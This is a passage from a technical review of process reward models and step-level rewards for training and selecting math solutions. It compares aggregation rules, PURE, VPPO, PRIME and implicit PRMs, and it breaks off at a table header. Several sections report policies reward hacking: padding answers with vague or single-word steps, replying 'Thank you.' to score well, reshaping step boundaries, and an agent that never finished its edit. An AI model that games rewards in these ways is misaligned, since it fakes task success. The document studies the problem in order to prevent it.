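Much of this comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The last step scored 2.8 to 5.5 points lower than the product on it, perhaps because a final step that only names an option gives a PRM little to judge. Without that benchmark, the last step scores higher than the product for two of the three PRMs, and on the Olympiad problems it does so for all three, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The minimum had the best overall average for Math-Shepherd's PRM, at 64.5%, so rollout labels don't guarantee that the last step will score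 best.

The Qwen team's own rollout data leaves out the steps after the first 0, so the product should suit it, but Zhang and colleagues argue for the last step. This may be because hard rollout labels often place the first 0 too late. In the earlier worked example, which used invented rollouts, the first 0 fell on step 7, the answer itself. If many solutions are like that, the last score contains most of the useful information, and multiplying in the earlier scores mainly adds noise.

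Ding and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first 0, but used soft labels just before it to make its position less decisive. They tested the minimum and the last step on eight solutions per problem, and then used each as a weight in a vote. The figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Training set | Minimum | Last step | Vote weighted by minimum | Vote weighted by last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
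| 101,000 samples | 69.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 197,000 samples | 70.1% | 68.9% | 70.2% | 69.3% |

For the PRM with more training data, the minimum beat the last step by 1.2 points, although all the labels came from rollouts. This is consistent with the labels, given that later steps are missing. But nearly three quarters of the gap comes from Olympiad problems, where the minimum scored 47.7% and the last step 44.2%. The minimum had no advantage with the smaller training set, which had the same kind of labels. This comparison also left out the product.

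Across these studies, knowing the labels helps predict when the last step will do badly, but it doesn't reliably predict which rule will do best. The rules often differ by only about a point, and a designer with a few hundred solved problems could try all three on them.

### When the lowest score is on the last step

The choice of rule matters less if the lowest score is usually the last step's. In the Qwen study, four PRMs gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's released PRMs.

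Zhang and colleagues conclude that these four PRMs have drifted towards judging outcomes, and they blame the practice of tuning PRMs for best-of-N.

The position of the minimum is weak evidence for this by itself. In the worked example, the first error is in step 4, but the cross-entropy PRM gives its lowest score to step 7, as it should if its scores estimate whether everything so far is correct. An ideal PRM trained on soft rollout labels would also give its lowest score to the final step of every wrong-answer solution. A majority vote got about a third of the best-of-8 problems wrong, so a substantial share of the individual solutions must have had wrong answers.

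The ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but contain a wrong step are better evidence for the conclusion, because a PRM that mainly judges the answer should miss their errors. The four PRMs located between 14% and 28% of these errors, at most about half the share that the released 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM located.

If a PRM gives its lowest score to the answer, selecting by the minimum is the same as selecting by the last step. The product still depends on the other scores, but one very low final score can dominate it. A good best-of-N result then shows that the PRM recognises right answers, but is little evidence that it can judge the steps before them. Aggregation rules can also perform almost equally well in a comparison because they depend largely on the same score.

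The Qwen team's PRM trained on rollout labels scored higher in best-of-8 than the one trained on human labels, but lower on F1. Aggregation probably doesn't explain this difference. Zhang and colleagues used the product for all PRMs in the main best-of-8 comparisons, and the rollout-trained PRM came first even though the product put it at a disadvantage if, as they argue, the last step suits rollout labels better.

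### Voting with solution scores

Weighted voting, the method in DeepMind's 2022 study, picks the answer with the highest total score, which protects against a single overrated solution. How much this helps seems to depend on the PRM. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain with their GPT-4-based PRM, and Ding and colleagues gained at most 0.4 points. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found weighted voting clearly better than best-of-N, and suggests that its weaker base model made the reward model easier to fool.

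The same study found that the product generally worked well for voting and the minimum for best-of-N. In one of its examples, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway at the same speed, and the problem is to find the hallway's length. The correct answer is 10 metres, but 139 of the sampled solutions gave 36 and 99 gave 10. When the votes were weighted by the solutions' scores, 10 received 23.7 and 36 received 11.3, so the correct answer was selected.

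The study doesn't explain why voting and best-of-N favour different rules, but a plausible reason is that voting adds up scores across solutions. Suppose 100 wrong solutions share an answer and each has a minimum of 0.4, while 40 correct ones each have a minimum of 0.9. Voting by the minimum gives the wrong answer a total of 40 and the right one 36. If the products are 0.05 and 0.6, because the wrong solutions contain several doubtful steps, the totals are 5 and 24. The product thus keeps many mediocre solutions from outvoting a smaller number of good ones. Best-of-N selects only the top solution, so it doesn't need this protection, but the product's bias against long solutions still affects it.

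## PURE and the correct prefix, where step scores become rewards in training

In best-of-N, a scoring mistake does harm only if one of the finished solutions contains the kind of step the PRM misjudges. In reinforcement learning, the scores are rewards, and training changes the model that writes the solutions (the policy) so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. If the PRM overrates some kind of step, the policy learns to write more of it. How easily this reward hacking happens depends partly on how the designer combines the step scores.

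*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of ways to combine step scores into one reward per solution. The researchers trained a small PRM on PRM800K and rewarded a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. The maximum worked best on GSM8K, while the average and the minimum left the policy worse than before. All four lowered accuracy on MATH. The ranking is hard to interpret because the policy was very weak and the training settings differed between methods.

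### Summing and extra steps

Reinforcement learning usually evaluates a step by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If acceptable steps have positive scores, each additional acceptable step raises the return of all the steps before it. Four steps that score 0.9 give the first step a return of 3.6, and ten such steps give it 9.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw a policy exploit this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. The solutions grew longer, and accuracy ended up lower than with the answer reward alone. One solution opens with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which score above 0.9, and ends with steps of a single word or emoji. Even these score between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total return is 146.

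Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to bound the total reward. One subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with 0, so an extra step can never raise the total. (CRM's logarithmic rewards have the same property.) The other uses the differences between neighbouring steps' scores as rewards, so most of the scores cancel in the sum.

### The lowest future score as the return

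PURE, the method of Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changes the return itself. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the step scores and $w$ the step with the lowest one. The return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Cheng and colleagues chose the minimum because people often rank finished solutions by it. Standard training code sums rewards, so PURE transforms the scores first:

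$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the lowest score gets all the weight, so the sum of the transformed rewards approaches that score. Cheng and colleagues trained with $T = 0.1$.

Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong. Suppose it scores four steps at 0.9, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4:

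| Step | Score | Weight | Transformed reward | Return in PURE | Return when summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | below 0.0001 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | below 0.0001 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.9999 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.4 |

Adding a fifth step that scores 0.6 raises the summed return of step 1 to 2.0 and that of step 3, the error, from −0.1 to 0.5. Training would then make the error more likely, unless other solutions to the problem had even higher returns. The returns in PURE stay the same.

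Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step solution in which the first three steps only plan and the other six work through the problem. Under summing, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the other six returns are negative, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. Under PURE, all nine returns are negative. Cheng and colleagues calculate with $T = 1$ that the penalty is largest at step 5, the first wrong step. At the temperature they used in training, however, the same scores give each of the first five steps a return of −0.66.

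PURE therefore penalises the correct steps before an error as much as the error itself. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that the earlier steps led the policy to the error. That is reasonable when the earlier steps follow a misguided plan, but not for steps 1 to 3 of the seven-step worked example, which any good solution might contain.

### How long the minimum stayed stable

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step rewards, training had collapsed by training step 25, and by training step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%. When they used the minimum instead, training stayed stable for over 200 training steps.

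| Reward | Five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PURE, step scores only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PURE, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Step scores alone did about as well as checked answers, and reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in roughly 30% of the training steps. The combined method's 53.3% overstates its advantage, because most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, of which it solved 33 and each of the others solved 24. But the combination probably does help, because on two other starting models, adding a few checked answers to the step scores beat checked answers alone by about 3.5 points even without AMC23.

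Reward hacking still appeared at training step 270 when the policy learned from step scores alone. The PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scores such a line as a harmless opening even though no solution follows. Taking the minimum step score can't fix this, because the only score is high.

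The policy also exploited the way the code split solutions into steps. In one variant, the baseline that the code subtracted from each reward put longer solutions at a disadvantage, so the policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps, which turned each solution into a single step.

Checking answers doesn't rule out a collapse either. In a run that combined answer checking with doubled step rewards, some long, repetitive solutions still ended in the right answer and earned full reward. Training collapsed within five updates after these solutions first appeared.

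Another remedy is to stop using step rewards before the policy learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with rewards for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, these rewards continued to rise while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often never finished the edit. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it scored with outcome rewards alone.

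### Rewarding the fraction of correct steps

A designer can also discard the step scores and keep only the position of the first error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, had a language model find the first error in each wrong solution, with a reference solution to compare against. If $f$ is the fraction of steps before the error, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f-\gamma)}}$$

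for a wrong solution and 1 for a correct one. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, apparently the values they used, the worked example has $f = 3/7$ and gets a reward of 0.33.

GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of solutions to the same problem, rewards each with 1 or 0 for its final answer, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. To address this, Chen and colleagues used the fraction reward only for such groups, and only in the first three of twelve passes through the data. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points over GRPO, depending on the policy and the judging model. Chen and colleagues expect less benefit when most failed solutions go wrong early, since these solutions have few correct steps to tell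 them apart.

The fraction reward uses the position of the error to rank whole solutions, and every step in a solution still gets the same credit.

### Save the Good Prefix

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the first error to treat the correct opening of a wrong solution differently from the rest. Its starting point is that failed solutions often begin well. Of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the error, and these correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. On eight of 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 full attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. This comparison favors the openings, because each one got 32 continuations of its own.

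Their method, VPPO, gives each token (a word or part of a word) the following credit:

$$c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is right},\\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and the token belongs to the rewarded prefix},\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and the token comes later}.\end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Training then subtracts the group's average credit, which makes the credit negative from the error on.

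Suppose a group consists of two wrong solutions with seven equally long steps each. One is the worked example, with its first error in step 4, and the other goes wrong in step 2. If VPPO rewards the whole correct prefix, the policy gets these signals:

| Reward | Worked example, steps 1–3 | Worked example, steps 4–7 | Other solution, step 1 | Other solution, steps 2–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
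| Fraction of correct steps | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| VPPO | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.36 | −0.14 |

The fraction reward makes the sign error in step 4 more likely, because the error occurs in the better of two bad solutions. It also makes the other solution's correct first step less likely. VPPO makes the error less likely and the correct first step more likely.

A group with many right answers has a high average, which can make the value of even a correct prefix negative. Liu and colleagues replaced these negative values with 0 for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of their starting models.

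### Locating the error during training

When the final answer is wrong, VPPO uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to locate the first error, which it takes to be the first step that scores below 0.8. On the wrong-answer solutions in ProcessBench, this threshold identifies the correct step 63.2% of the time, a step too early 25.0% of the time, a step too late 7.3% of the time, and no error in the remaining 4.5% of cases.

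Liu and colleagues consider only late placements harmful, since these reward wrong steps. An early placement penalises some correct steps, but a reward for the final answer alone would have penalised them too. This is why the threshold is strict. At 0.5, exact matches are nearly as common (61.3%), but late placements double to 14.6%.

The policy learned to exploit this rule too. Liu and colleagues ask it to number its steps, and it began splitting its work into many tiny ones. When a large step contains an error, splitting it moves the text before the error into separate correct steps, which earn credit. To counter this, Liu and colleagues withhold credit from the end of the correct prefix, over a stretch as long as the problem statement. In one example, the solution had 26 steps without this change and four with it. The change raised the smaller base model's average accuracy from 34.4% to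 35.4%, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the stretch is a rule of thumb.

### Results for the correct prefix

Liu and colleagues trained three policies on MATH problems and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answer, no division by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
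| Average step score and final answer | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Fraction of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Averaging the raw step scores did worse than ignoring them, although the scores came from one of the better open PRMs. VPPO came first for all three policies. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the fairer baseline is the second row, which it beats by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The researchers seem to have used these same benchmarks to decide which policies should have negative prefix values replaced with 0. With the opposite decision for each policy, the lead shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

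The fraction reward may not have been tested at its best settings. Liu and colleagues used values they got from Chen and colleagues by email, which keep a wrong solution's reward at or below 0.00005. In a group with a right answer, that is practically 0. In all-wrong groups, where Chen and colleagues used the reward, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the tiny differences, so the effect on the comparison is unclear.

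*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the position of the first mistake helps. It compared two ways of using the same language model as a judge. In one, the model only decided whether a solution was correct. In the other, it also located the first mistake, and training penalised only the text from there on. With the strongest judge and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, locating the mistake raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.4% to 65.7%. The gains on programming problems were mostly smaller, and one of the six comparisons there was a tie.

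Han and colleagues give the correct prefix almost no credit of its own and mainly exempt it from the penalty. When they rewarded it as strongly as a correct solution, accuracy fell to 64.0% and the average response grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, probably because a longer prefix earned more reward. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit. Varying $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 made little difference, but raising it to 0.9 lowered accuracy to 33.0%, below that of GRPO.

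VPPO and Cliff give the same positive credit to every step of a solution that reaches the right answer. In the coat example, this includes the wrong subtraction that a later step corrects, so the policy learns to repeat the mistake along with the correction.

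## Implicit process rewards from outcome labels

VPPO and Cliff each need a second model that can locate a mistake. An implicit PRM produces step rewards without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains an ORM on whether final answers are correct, but calculates its reward from the probabilities that two language models assign to a solution. A reward calculated this way can be split into one reward per step.

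### A reward made from two language models

A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole solution. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model, usually a copy of $\pi_\theta$ from before training. The reward for a solution $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

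The implicit reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely and negative if less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets the reward's scale, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05.

Let $l$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, which turns a reward into a number between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is

$$-\big[\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big)\big].$$

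An ordinary ORM can use the same loss and differs only in how it calculates $r$. Another option is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem. If $y^+$ reaches the right answer and $y^-$ reaches a wrong one, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$.

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The reward of step $t$ is the same ratio over that step alone:

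$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The step rewards add up to $r(y)$, and the loss depends only on this total. In the seven-step worked example, where the final answer is wrong, a total of −3 gives a loss of 0.05. The loss is the same whether the −3 comes entirely from the sign error in step 4, entirely from the last line, or equally from all seven steps. Information about the error's location has to come from other solutions, such as ones that share the first three steps but reach the right answer.

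### The prefix sum as an average over completions

Yuan and colleagues justify the step rewards with an identity. Let $a$ be the solution up to step $t$, $c$ a possible completion, and $q_t$ the sum of the first $t$ step rewards. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\Big[e^{\,r(a,c)/\beta}\Big].$$

In words, the prefix sum is an exponential average of the rewards of all the complete solutions that the reference model could write from that point. Their proof works backwards from the last token by induction, but there is a shorter one. By the definition of the reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so the expectation equals

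$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(c\mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid a)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\sum_c \pi_\theta(c\mid a) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The reference model's probabilities for the completions cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for them add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$.

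Suppose that after the first three steps of the worked example only two completions are possible. Completion A gets the sign right and reaches the correct answer, and completion B makes the sign error and fails. With $\beta = 1$ and invented probabilities:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Completion A, given steps 1–3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
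| Completion B, given steps 1–3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Whole solution with A | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| Whole solution with B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.3 | −1.20 |

The reference model chooses A and B equally often, so the average ratio is $0.5 \times 2.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. The logarithm of this average is 0.41, which is the reward of steps 1 to 3, consistent with the identity.

Yuan and colleagues call $q_t$ an exact expectation of the outcome reward and therefore a Q-value. This is a little loose, because $q_t$ is 0.41 here, while the ordinary average of the two rewards is −0.11. The exponential average always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, here 0.99. For fixed rewards, it approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. Soft rollout labels are averages and hard ones are maximums, so Yuan and colleagues argue that $q_t$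 may avoid the underestimates of soft labels and the overestimates of hard ones.

### What the identity leaves open

The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on which answers are correct, or even on training, so the identity holds for any two language models as long as the reference gives nonzero probability to everything the other can write. If the trained model in the example instead gave A 0.10 and B 0.90, the average ratio would still be 1.5 and steps 1 to 3 would still have a reward of 0.41. But the sign error would have a reward of +0.59, and the correct continuation would have −1.61.

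The identity therefore shows only that a prefix score is consistent with the model's own rewards for completions. A low step reward is evidence of a real error only if those rewards track correctness, including on completions outside the training data. This also limits the comparison with rollout labels. Math-Shepherd's labels come from checking real answers, whereas the bounds on $q_t$ are the average and maximum of the model's own reward, so lying between them doesn't make $q_t$ more accurate than those labels.

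The identity also limits how large the rewards can be. For an empty prefix, it implies that $e^{r/\beta}$ averages exactly 1 over the reference model's solutions. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time and all its correct solutions have the same reward. That reward can't exceed $0.05 \times \log 2 \approx 0.035$, so $\sigma(r)$ can't exceed 0.509, although cross-entropy is lowest when $\sigma(r)$ is close to 1 for correct solutions. Training can still fit the particular solutions in the dataset, because each long solution starts with a tiny probability that can increase by a very large factor. High rewards for those solutions may not carry over to other correct ones.

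An experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. An implicit PRM is still a language model, so they had theirs solve MATH500 problems directly. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 45.2% before reward training, but only 28.6% after training with cross-entropy and 25.8% after training with DPO. They present this as an unexpected trade-off between judging solutions and writing them.

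The definition of the reward implies that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's correct solutions equals the trained model's accuracy divided by the reference model's. For DPO, this is 25.8/45.2, or about 0.57. The average over the reference model's wrong solutions is higher, at 74.2/54.8, or about 1.35. These figures are exact only if both accuracies come from sampling at the models' own probabilities. A few wrong solutions with very high rewards could raise the second average above the first even if most correct solutions outrank most wrong ones. Those few solutions could also distort prefix scores, which are averages of the same quantity.

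### The same average over real outcomes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, apply the same exponential average to checked answers. They sample 16 rollouts from every step, give each one a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and label the step with

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\big),$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that succeed and $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. As $\eta$ approaches 0 this becomes the soft label, and as $\eta$ grows it approaches the hard label. Step 6 of the worked example, with its soft label of 0.25 and hard label of 1, would get 0.48 with $\eta = 2$ and 0.86 with $\eta = 10$, the two values they used in their main experiments.

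In one test, they used PRMs to pick the best of 16 solutions to each training problem, then fine-tuned the solution-writing model on those picks. A Mistral model that initially solved 28.6% of MATH problems reached 30.4% with soft labels, 31.5% with hard labels and 32.5% with the new labels. A DeepSeek model that started at 42.8% stayed there with soft labels, but reached 43.8% with hard labels and 44.7% with the new labels. The new labels' advantage is small, but it also appears in most of their best-of-N tests. Some of it may come from tuning, because they tried seven values of $\eta$, and soft and hard labels are the two extremes of the same formula.

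Yuan and colleagues cite these results to support their method. The results are good evidence for exponential averages of real outcomes, but an implicit PRM averages a learned reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' method also requires the rollouts that an implicit PRM is designed to avoid.

### Best-of-N results and the cost of labels

Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and trained reward models on them. For best-of-N, they scored each solution by its lowest step reward. These are average accuracies on MATH500 over three generators and over N of 4, 16 and 64:

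| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single solution | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log-probabilities, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented on the same data | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |

These results are now dated, since the weakest generator solved under 10% of the problems. At the time, the method's main attraction was that it required less computation. Eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution require 80 extra completions, and the reimplemented Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training combined.

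DPO may have done better than cross-entropy because it uses only the difference between two rewards, so a ceiling on the rewards of correct solutions matters less. On solutions from the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy with cross-entropy fell from 70.6% to 67.2% as N rose from 4 to 64, while accuracy with DPO stayed at about 72%. With weighted voting, cross-entropy did best instead.

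The second row of the table makes these gains harder to interpret. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring each step by the probability it assigned to the text, produced about 60% of the improvement that the DPO version achieved over a single solution. Much of the benefit in best-of-N may therefore come from a capable model assigning higher probability to correct solutions, which it can do without locating errors.

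The researchers also continued training the DPO version on Math-Shepherd's rollout step labels, aiming to raise the rewards of good steps and lower those of bad ones, but this brought no gain. The printed averages are 49.3% without step labels and 49.2% with them. These don't match the individual results in the same table, which average about 50.4% and 50.1%.

Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, because their rollout labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. Another reason for caution is that the printed loss uses the absolute value of the step reward, so a negative label on a step whose reward is already below zero would pull that reward up towards zero. The absolute value may be a misprint. The experiment also didn't use human first-error labels, so it provides little evidence about their value.

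Rollout-based labels did help on tasks where a model acts in an environment, such as shopping on a website or playing a text game. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an explicit reward model on step values, which a tree search estimated from many continuations, and an implicit one on outcomes alone. Across nine tasks, a single attempt scored 52.7. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 54.7 with the implicit model and 61.5 with the explicit one. On a game about science experiments, choosing with the implicit model lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.4.

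### PRIME and updating the reward model during training

Cheap labels are more valuable in reinforcement learning. Retraining the PRM on the policy's latest solutions should make reward hacking harder, but collecting step labels for every batch would be very expensive. An implicit PRM can be trained using only labels for whether each final answer is correct, which the training process already produces. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build PRIME in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*.

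The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one model. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. The researchers' code removes problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
3. The implicit PRM gives every token a reward, and then trains on the checked answers with cross-entropy.
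4. The policy trains on the token rewards and the checked answers together.

For solution $i$ of $K$, the training signal at token $t$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s\ge t}\Big(r_s^i - \bar r^{\,-i}\Big) + \Big(o^i - \bar o^{\,-i}\Big),$$

where $r_s^i$ is the reward of token $s$ and $o^i$ is the outcome. The terms $\bar r^{\,-i}$ and $\bar o^{\,-i}$ are the averages of these over the other solutions to the same problem. (The general formula can also discount later rewards.)

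PRIME rewards tokens rather than steps, so policies can't hack the reward by exploiting how solutions are divided into steps, as policies trained with PURE and VPPO did. But because PRIME sums all future rewards, correct steps before an error still share its penalty. If the implicit PRM gave the seven steps of the worked example 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −1.5, 0, 0 and 0, their returns before subtracting the averages would be −1.2, −1.3, −1.4, −1.5, 0, 0 and 0. The first three steps would have returns almost as low as the sign error's, even though the implicit PRM had located the error perfectly.

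Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and programming problems. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 28.8% to 43.9% after 592 training steps. At step 240, the fair point of comparison, PRIME reached 41.0% and training on checked answers alone reached 36.9%. PRIME was ahead on six benchmarks and tied on the seventh. It reached the other method's final training reward in 40% as many steps.

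Updating the PRM was important in these experiments. A PRM trained in advance on extra solutions and then frozen did worse than one that started from the initial policy and kept learning. Even when the pre-trained PRM was also updated, it did worse than the one that started from the initial policy.

The implicit PRM learns from the same checked answers as the policy, so it adds no new information about correctness. Any benefit must come from how it distributes credit among tokens, based on patterns across many solutions. Later comparisons found a smaller benefit. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with GRPO from the same starting model but on a different set of benchmarks, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with four other models.

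| Comparison | Starting model | Checked answers only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Eurus-2-7B-SFT | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Eurus-2-7B-SFT | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% |

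PRIME helped the Qwen-based models and slightly hurt the Llama ones, but the Llama models solved so few problems that their differences mean little. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PRIME scored higher than GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks but 2.2 points lower on both programming benchmarks.

The same tests included SPRO, which uses the log-ratio between the policy itself and a reference model as the token reward, with no separate reward model. SPRO averaged 38.4% and beat PRIME on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' own method did best, at 40.7%. It takes step scores from an explicit PRM and divides each score among the step's tokens according to how much each token affects it. They argue that PRIME's credit assignment can be only as good as its reward model, which is learned from outcomes during training. That is plausible, but SPRO's results suggest that it is also possible to improve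 on PRIME without a model trained to assess correctness.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the log-ratio reward to agents. Each step is one of the agent's actions, the reference is the policy from the previous update, and a DPO-style loss compares two attempts at the same task. This loss only requires a label for which attempt went better, so the outcome doesn't have to be a simple success or failure.

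### Poor error location and the prefix-value remedy

If implicit step rewards identify errors, they should do well on ProcessBench. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained an implicit PRM from Qwen3-0.6B and tested two ways of scoring a step. Applying $\sigma$ to the sum of all rewards up to the end of the step, as Yuan and colleagues suggested, gave an average F1 of 23.8. Using only the step's own reward gave 25.4. Both scores are low, partly because the starting model was small, and the F1 with Qwen3-8B was 42.2. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5.

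Gao, Chen and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The loss constrains only the total score of a finished solution, but locating errors requires scores for unfinished ones. The way the total is divided among tokens can then reflect formatting or other features that correlate with success. The training solutions in their experiment also had a distinctive format with labelled step types, which ProcessBench lacks, so the test measures both how well the rewards locate errors and how well they transfer to a new format.

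Their remedy, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but applies the outcome label to every prefix. The score after $t$ tokens is the average log-ratio so far, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}.$$

For a solution of $T$ tokens with outcome $l$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,l\log\sigma(v_t-m)+(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(v_t+m)\big)\Big].$$

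The margin $m$ pushes the scores of successful and failed solutions further apart. They used $\beta = 10$ and $m = 5$.

Every prefix of the worked example gets the label 0, as it did for DeepMind's ORM. These labels make sense if the score is meant to measure reachability, because each solution is then a single rollout from each of its prefixes. But the labels are noisy, and any one of them can be misleading, as in the coat example, where the wrong subtraction gets a 1.

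| Starting model and scoring | Implicit PRM, F1 | IPVRM, F1 |
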